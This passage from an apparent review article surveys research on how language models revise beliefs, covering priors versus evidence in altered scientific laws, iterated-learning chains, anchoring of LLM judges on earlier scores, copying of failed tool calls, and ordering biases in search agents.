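Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B answered 0.643. It had identified the right protein, but its answer moved only 55% of the way from 0.25 to the correct probability. With reasoning, it answered 0.967, then typically used thousands more tokens rechecking the result.

In the harder version, which calls for a simulation, the researchers also told Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason without one. In one example, it gave two of the four proteins a probability of zero, when the correct values were 16% and 26%. This kind of error can be permanent, because no later evidence can raise a prior of zero.

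Filbry and colleagues also let the Bayesian agent choose its own experiments, to see how much bad updates hurt the models' results. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the true protein was at least 30 points lower than the agent's. Gemma-4-31B matched the agent when it used reasoning.

The models in Akke and colleagues' study had to judge the likelihoods for themselves. They may have overestimated how much a few yields reveal about the best reaction, then updated sensibly given that assumption. The belief measures can't distinguish this from faulty updating.

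### When the familiar law is wrong

In *SCIGAME*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) put models' prior beliefs in direct conflict with evidence. They simulated worlds that follow a known scientific law and matching worlds where they altered the law, for example by changing an exponent or making two inputs interact. Twenty of the laws are classics, and another 24 come from papers published between April and September 2026, after the models' stated knowledge cutoffs. The measurements contain no random noise.

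In the easier task, the model sees both the original and the altered formula and must choose which one applies. Without any data, GPT-6 Astra chose correctly for 98% of the original classical laws and none of the altered ones, so it almost always picked the familiar law. When it could run experiments, it chose correctly for all of them. For the recent laws, one experiment was enough in over 95% of cases.

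In the harder task, the model has to find the formula itself, using either four measurements it is given or experiments it chooses one at a time. The table shows how often its formula accurately predicted new measurements in worlds based on classical laws.

| Model | Original law, four measurements | Original law, own experiments | Altered law, four measurements | Altered law, own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
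| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 20% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 18% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 18% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 75% | 15% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 87% | 48% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 78% | 37% | 10% | 3% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar priors may keep models from accepting altered laws. They emphasise a stricter measure that also requires the exact formula. By that measure, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on only 1.7% of the altered classical laws, and every other model succeeded on none.

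But the strict measure is weak evidence of whether a model gave up its prior. The researchers checked that the original laws fail the prediction test in the altered worlds, so GPT-6 Astra must have abandoned the familiar law in the 95% of cases where its predictions were accurate. It often fitted the data with a different expression, such as a polynomial. Exact formulas are also hard to find when no familiar law interferes. In the recent collection, GPT-6 Astra found 19.4% of the original formulas and 16.7% of the altered ones, while its predictions were accurate at least 98% of the time for both.

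Correcting the prior took a lot of evidence. On the altered recent laws, most successes came after 9 to 64 experiments, and a few of GPT-6 Astra's took more than 256. With eight measurements, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 65% of cases when the researchers chose the measurements and in 31% when it chose them itself. So better choices of experiments would have helped, as in the chemistry campaigns.

The weaker models' results are harder to interpret. Qwen3.7 Plus also did much worse on the original laws when it chose its own experiments, so failure to revise a prior belief can't be the only cause. An episode also counted as a failure if the model broke the rules about when to stop experimenting.

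### How often a written hypothesis changes

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for belief revision in the written records of more than 25,000 agent runs. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or gpt-oss-120b in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required a hypothesis, such as identifying the ions dissolved in a sample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled each step in the records as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and then recorded which steps depended on which.

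| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Never updates a belief | 71% |
| Leaves a result unused | 68% |
| States a claim without testing it | 53% |
| Revises a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Uses several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

The 26% is a share of all runs, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent, so it doesn't measure how often agents accept a refutation. That would require counting only the runs where a refutation occurred. An agent can also leave one result unused and still respond to the others. Unused results were less common in tasks that required a hypothesis (60%) than in procedural ones (82%), where an agent often has no belief to revise.

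The labels also capture only what the agent wrote. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that a planning agent moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence and then to new hypotheses without ever stating an updated belief. The evidence may still have shaped the new hypotheses, but when an agent doesn't state its updates, others can't easily check which result changed what it did next.

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better software around the model can't fix these problems. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the surrounding software for 1.5%. But they compared only two common software designs, neither of which made the agent maintain rival hypotheses.

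Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, tested an agent that keeps several causal models of a system and chooses experiments for which those models predict different results. Each model's prediction is recorded before the agent sees the result. The agent turns the errors into written corrections, revises the models, and discards any revision that contradicts earlier results. On a set of unfamiliar physical laws, this raised GPT-5.4's average score for explaining the law from 40% to 65%, and GPT-5.5's from 52% to 75%, and both used fewer experiments. Four other ways of improving the agent, including one that revises scientific principles written in ordinary language, did not raise either language model's explanation score.

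## Loops in which a model reads its own earlier answers

By the tenth round of a series of trials, an agent's context may hold its nine earlier proposals, its reasons for them and the scores they received. Only the scores add information about the task, because the model produced the rest from what it already had, but the earlier proposals can still act as anchors.

A wrong answer can therefore persist in a loop for two reasons. The model's weights may lead it to give that answer whatever the context contains, or the model may repeat the answer only because it is in the context. As with the defaults supplied in searches for training settings, an experimenter can tell these apart by putting a different answer in the context and checking whether the model switches to it.

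### A chain of learners drifts to the prior

Suppose first that a loop returns only earlier answers. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analysed this case as a model of how languages change. In this process, called *iterated learning*, each learner hears some speech from the previous learner, infers which language it came from, and then speaks to the next learner.

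Say a language can form its plurals in one of two ways, A or B. Every learner starts with an 80% prior for A, and speakers use the wrong form 10% of the time. Each learner hears a single plural. After hearing an A, the learner should put the probability of A at 97%. After hearing a B, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = 31\%.$$

Each learner then picks a form at random with these probabilities. If the first speaker uses B, the next learner adopts A with a probability of 0.9 × 31% + 0.1 × 97%, or 37%. For the four learners after that, the probabilities are 57%, 68%, 74% and 77%. The probability levels off at 80%, which is the prior.

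The first speaker's evidence enters the chain once, while every learner applies the prior again. A single learner who heard the first speaker use B three times in a row would give A a probability of only 0.5%. The chain produces just as many plurals, but nearly all of them come from the learners rather than the first speaker.

This result requires learners to choose at random in proportion to their beliefs. Griffiths and Kalish show that the outcome is more complicated if learners always adopt the more probable form. In the example, everyone would then copy whatever they heard, and slips of the tongue would eventually make A and B equally common. But if the prior for A were 95%, a learner who heard B would still give A a probability of 68%, so the chain would amplify the 95% prior into adoption of A by every learner. A language model at temperature 0 is closer to these learners than to ones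 who choose at random.

Laboratory loops differ from this chain because each measurement adds data the model didn't write. The drift is a greater risk when an agent keeps revising its own text without testing it.

### Using the drift to measure GPT-4's priors

If a chain of this kind ends at the prior, researchers can use one to find out what a model's prior is. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, did this with GPT-4. One chain concerned how long men live:

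1. The prompt gives a man's current age, say 20, and asks what age he will reach. The model answers 65.
2. Software draws a new current age at random between 1 and 65, and gets 51.
3. A new prompt asks about a man of 51. The model answers 78, the software draws an age between 1 and 78, and so on.

The researchers ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each quantity. Estimates of lifespans settled after about two rounds and cake baking times after three, but film earnings took 11. The most common values matched those from earlier chains with people, though GPT-4's answers often varied less. For the reigns of pharaohs, GPT-4's distribution differed from people's and was more accurate, because people tend to assume modern lifespans.

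A recovered prior should also predict the model's answers to other questions. On questions about how strongly a protein affects a gene, predictions from the recovered prior correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4's judgements, compared with 0.85 for a prior in which every strength is equally likely. For proteins that suppress a gene, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the recovered prior did slightly worse on a measure of error. These results are fairly modest evidence that the method found the right prior.

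Zhu and Griffiths also used chains to predict future events, and obtained median dates of 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a Mars colony. These dates can't be checked yet, and they depend on an assumption about how each event relates to a preceding milestone, such as human-level AI or a Moon colony.

### When the chain produces a false prior

GPT-4's chains about coins ended near 0% or 100% heads. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a simpler explanation for this than a belief that most coins always land the same way. In this task, the model is given the result of 10 flips and predicts the number of heads in 100. If the model just multiplies by ten, 3 heads become a prediction of 30, and the software then simulates 10 new flips with a 30% chance of heads. Eventually a set of flips comes up all heads or all tails, and the chain stays at 100% or 0% from then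 on.

The model in this example has no prior about coins. The expected number of heads stays at 3, so 30% of such chains must end at all heads and 70% at all tails. Starting with 7 heads would reverse the percentages. Varying the starting point therefore tests whether a chain samples from real beliefs, because a chain that does should end in the same place wherever it starts.

GPT-4o mini failed the test, with results that closely followed the multiply-by-ten prediction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with estimates centred on 50%. GPT-4o's chains always ended at 100% heads, apparently because the model avoided predicting zero heads, so a chain could get stuck only at all heads. Cui and Yu didn't test the version of GPT-4 that produced the original coin result, so their explanation of that result is plausible but unconfirmed. The life expectancy result looks much more reliable, because every model's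 chains ended in similar places wherever they started.

### Default opinions and opening remarks

The chains show a prior taking over when nothing opposes it. In a conversation, the prior competes with whatever the other speaker has just said. Brockers and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had two copies of a model discuss topics such as climate change and free will for five rounds. They assigned each copy an opinion $x$ between −2 (strongly disagree) and 2 (strongly agree) and then measured how it changed. Leaving out the weakening of each effect over time, their formula for the change in the second speaker's opinion is

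$$\Delta x = \alpha\,(x_{\text{partner}} - x) + \beta_1 (b - x) + \beta_2 (2 - x) + \beta_3 (x_{\text{first}} - x).$$

The first term is the pull of the partner's current opinion. The second contains $b$, the model's default stance on the topic, which is a domain prior. The third is a tendency to agree with any statement, and the last is anchoring on the partner's opening opinion.

Suppose the second speaker is neutral, at 0, the partner opened at −2 and has since moved to −1, and the model's default is 1.5. With invented strengths of 0.2 for the partner, 0.4 for the default, 0.1 for the anchor and 0 for agreement, the change is −0.2 + 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.2, so the speaker moves away from both of its partner's positions.

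Across six models, most of them small, the pull towards the default was usually the strongest, followed by the pull towards the partner's current opinion. Anchoring on the opening opinion was typically weaker and varied a lot between models. The default seems to come from the model's weights. When the researchers trained a model on messages that took a particular view of climate change, the opinion its discussions converged on moved towards that view.

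In these conversations, which had no correct answers and no outcomes, the model's prior about the subject outweighed the recent text. In the experiments that follow, either the model had little or no prior about the subject, or the researchers changed the text while keeping the task the same.

### A low score from an earlier round

Developers often use one model to grade another's work and send it back for revision until the grade is high enough. The next grading prompt may include the previous score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tests how that score affects the new grade, using 20 texts of moderate to good quality that stayed the same throughout. The judge models graded each text from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counting as acceptance. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In another, the researchers also labeled the text a revision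 and included the attempt number and an earlier score, which they had drawn at random from below 4.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
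| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges, all except Llama-3.1-8B, gave significantly lower scores. The changes in acceptance for the two Llama models at the bottom of the table could be due to chance. The effect was weakest for code reviews, where the average score fell by 0.05, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text.

With ordinary anchoring, an earlier score of 1 would lower the new score more than an earlier score of 3. The researchers examined the probabilities that two of the models gave to each score. Adding the extra lines changed these probabilities markedly, but changing the earlier score within the low range had little effect. The judges may have been responding to the earlier attempt's failure. The design can't isolate the effect of the score, because the prompt with the score also contained the attempt number.

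Relying on the score was partly reasonable, since the judge wasn't told it was random. But the prompt said the score belonged to an earlier attempt, and a revised text should get credit for its improvements. In a separate test on a company's data, with correct labels from people, showing a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of corrections and turned 10% of correct judgements into the wrong label. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the earlier score reduced the effect on numerical scores, though the warning improved accuracy on the company's data.

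### A long run of "yes" or "no"

Earlier verdicts might influence a judge even when they concern other items. Sid-Ali (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 11 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether some code was ready for release or whether a meal was healthy. Some questions came with no history, and others followed 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers, in which 90% of the verdicts were "no", 90% were "yes", or the two were balanced.

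On average, the histories moved answers about 5 percentage points towards "no". Sid-Ali concludes that models follow the prevailing verdict, but this average combines all three kinds of history, and even the balanced ones moved answers towards "no". The average therefore mixes the effect of following the history with that of becoming more negative in any long conversation. The paper also defines positive scores as following the history but then interprets negative scores that way, which makes the results for individual models hard to use. Comparing the same items after different histories gives better evidence. Mostly negative histories changed the answers 1.62 times as much as mostly positive ones, as one would expect if the two effects add up when the history is mostly "no" and partly cancel when it is mostly "yes".

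The standardised effect was about twice as large on items where a model's answers varied without any history, and five earlier verdicts had the same effect as 50. The first result would make sense if the model were learning how common bad submissions are, since a reviewer who has rejected nine of the last ten might reasonably be warier of a borderline eleventh. The second is harder to explain that way, because 50 verdicts give much more information than five about how common bad submissions are.

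The proposed remedy is to start a fresh conversation for each item. This loses nothing when the items are unrelated, but it is poor advice for an agent retrying a task it has just failed.

### Copying a call that has just failed

When an agent calls a tool incorrectly, the surrounding software usually adds both the call and the error message to the context. A sensible agent should then be less likely to write the same call. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this with the *corrective gain*

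$$G = \log P(\text{call} \mid \text{before}) - \log P(\text{call} \mid \text{after}),$$

where "before" is the context without the failed call and "after" is the same context with the call and its error message. A positive gain means that the failure made the call less likely. For all six models tested, the gain was negative. They were very small, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

Given four possible calls, the models assigned the failed one a probability of 6% before the failure and 54% after it. When they always picked the most probable next token, they copied the failed call exactly on 19% of items, up from 0% before the failure. Gumaan, not the models, made each mistake by altering the correct call, for instance by leaving out a required argument. The increase must therefore come from the added text rather than a prior in favour of the wrong call.

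That text contains the failed call and the error message. To separate their effects, the experiment replaces the error message with a neutral one that acknowledges the call without indicating whether it worked. Suppose the log-probability of the failed call is −20 at first, −4 after the call and a neutral message, and −3 after the call and an error message. The presence of the call then raises the log-probability by 16, and the information that it failed raises it by 1 more. In the actual results, the presence of the call accounted for 83% of the effect.

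The error message itself had a small, inconsistent effect. In tool calls, it made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because the message repeated the tool name and the argument. In program repair, it made repetition slightly less likely, so the models were evidently using some information from the error, but copying was a much stronger influence.

This explains why some obvious remedies fail. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help, because the call was still in the context. Deleting the failed attempt led to 2.6 times as many exact repeats as leaving it in. The deletion removed the anchor but restored the prompt that had produced the mistake, and a model that always picks the most probable token will make the same mistake again. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect and eliminated exact repeats.

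Copying was weaker in the larger of these models, so it may be a minor problem for the much larger ones that run most agents. It could still contribute to failures when an agent sees its broken code again each round, as in the TVM IR tasks where success rates fell, but nobody has tested that.

### First answers about invented creatures

Larger models can also keep an answer after the facts have changed. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave models rules about things with made-up names, such as Kitylu and Atool, so that prior knowledge of the subject could not affect their answers. A rule might be that members of one group normally have some property. They then added facts to the conversation one at a time, including exceptions to the rule, and after each fact asked the model whether a conclusion still held. Software worked out the correct answer at every step.

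The table shows how often a model kept its first answer even though the correct answer had changed. *Default reasoning* uses general rules with exceptions, while *inheritance* uses categories that pass properties down to their members.

| Model | Default reasoning | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 48% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 40% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19% | 7% |
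| Gemma-4-31B | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2% | 0% |

Turning on reasoning almost eliminated the problem in Qwen3-32B. GPT-5 mini, the other configuration with reasoning, also rarely kept its first answer, but Gemma-4-31B did nearly as well without reasoning.

GPT-5 mini did worse on a second measure. When it had just answered "yes" in a default reasoning task and the next fact defeated the conclusion, it gave the right answer only 20% of the time, but in 95% of these cases it correctly said that the new fact weakened the conclusion. GPT-5.1 gave the right answer in only 3.5% of such cases. A model can evidently recognise contrary evidence and still not change its conclusion, at least for a while.

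Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a default answer could produce the same numbers. A model that said "yes" to everything would be right after every supporting fact and wrong after every defeating one. The experiment also never removes the model's earlier answers from the conversation, so it doesn't establish that reading them caused the error. The model might have combined the rules incorrectly in a fresh prompt too.

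### Dead ends and the order of search results

Search agents offer a better test of whether it matters that the model did the earlier work itself. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built small collections of documents about fictional people and events and had ten models search them for answers. They filled the context before some searches with ten steps of work on an approach that led nowhere, and before others with ten neutral steps of the same length.

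After the dead end, Claude Opus 5 switched to a productive approach 15 percentage points less often than after the neutral history, and Qwen3-Next 64 points less often. MiniMax M2.5 showed no difference. Context length can't explain these drops, because it was the same in both cases. Telling the model that the work was its own or someone else's had no detectable effect. The content of the record made the difference, as it did with the small models that copied mistakes they hadn't made.

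A wrong suggestion from the user lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points, and the model's searches returned evidence against the suggestion much less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 15 points of accuracy, even though its searches returned such evidence as often as without the suggestion. Opus 5's accuracy did not fall.

In the anchoring test, the first page of search results contained one document that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer, and one neutral document. The researchers changed only the order of the right-answer and wrong-answer documents. The agent could make three tool calls, enough to search once and open both. In a second version, the prompt supplied all the evidence in full, and the model didn't search. The table shows how many percentage points more often models adopted the wrong answer when its document came first.

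| Model | Searching | All evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 |

Order had a detectable effect on nine of the ten models when they searched. For the tenth, Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to tell. When the prompt supplied everything, order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next.

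The two versions differ in more than who collects the evidence. A searching agent first sees snippets of about nine words and has to make a tool call to read a whole document, so the task is harder. Several models also declined to choose an answer in most of their searches (GLM-5 did so in 89%), so order could change fewer results.

The records of which documents each agent opened help explain the effect. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 trials. It never chose the wrong answer in those 58 trials, but it did in 43% of the other 142. Its error was to stop looking too soon, much like Gemini's failure to try the tank top. MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in 181 of 200 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them.
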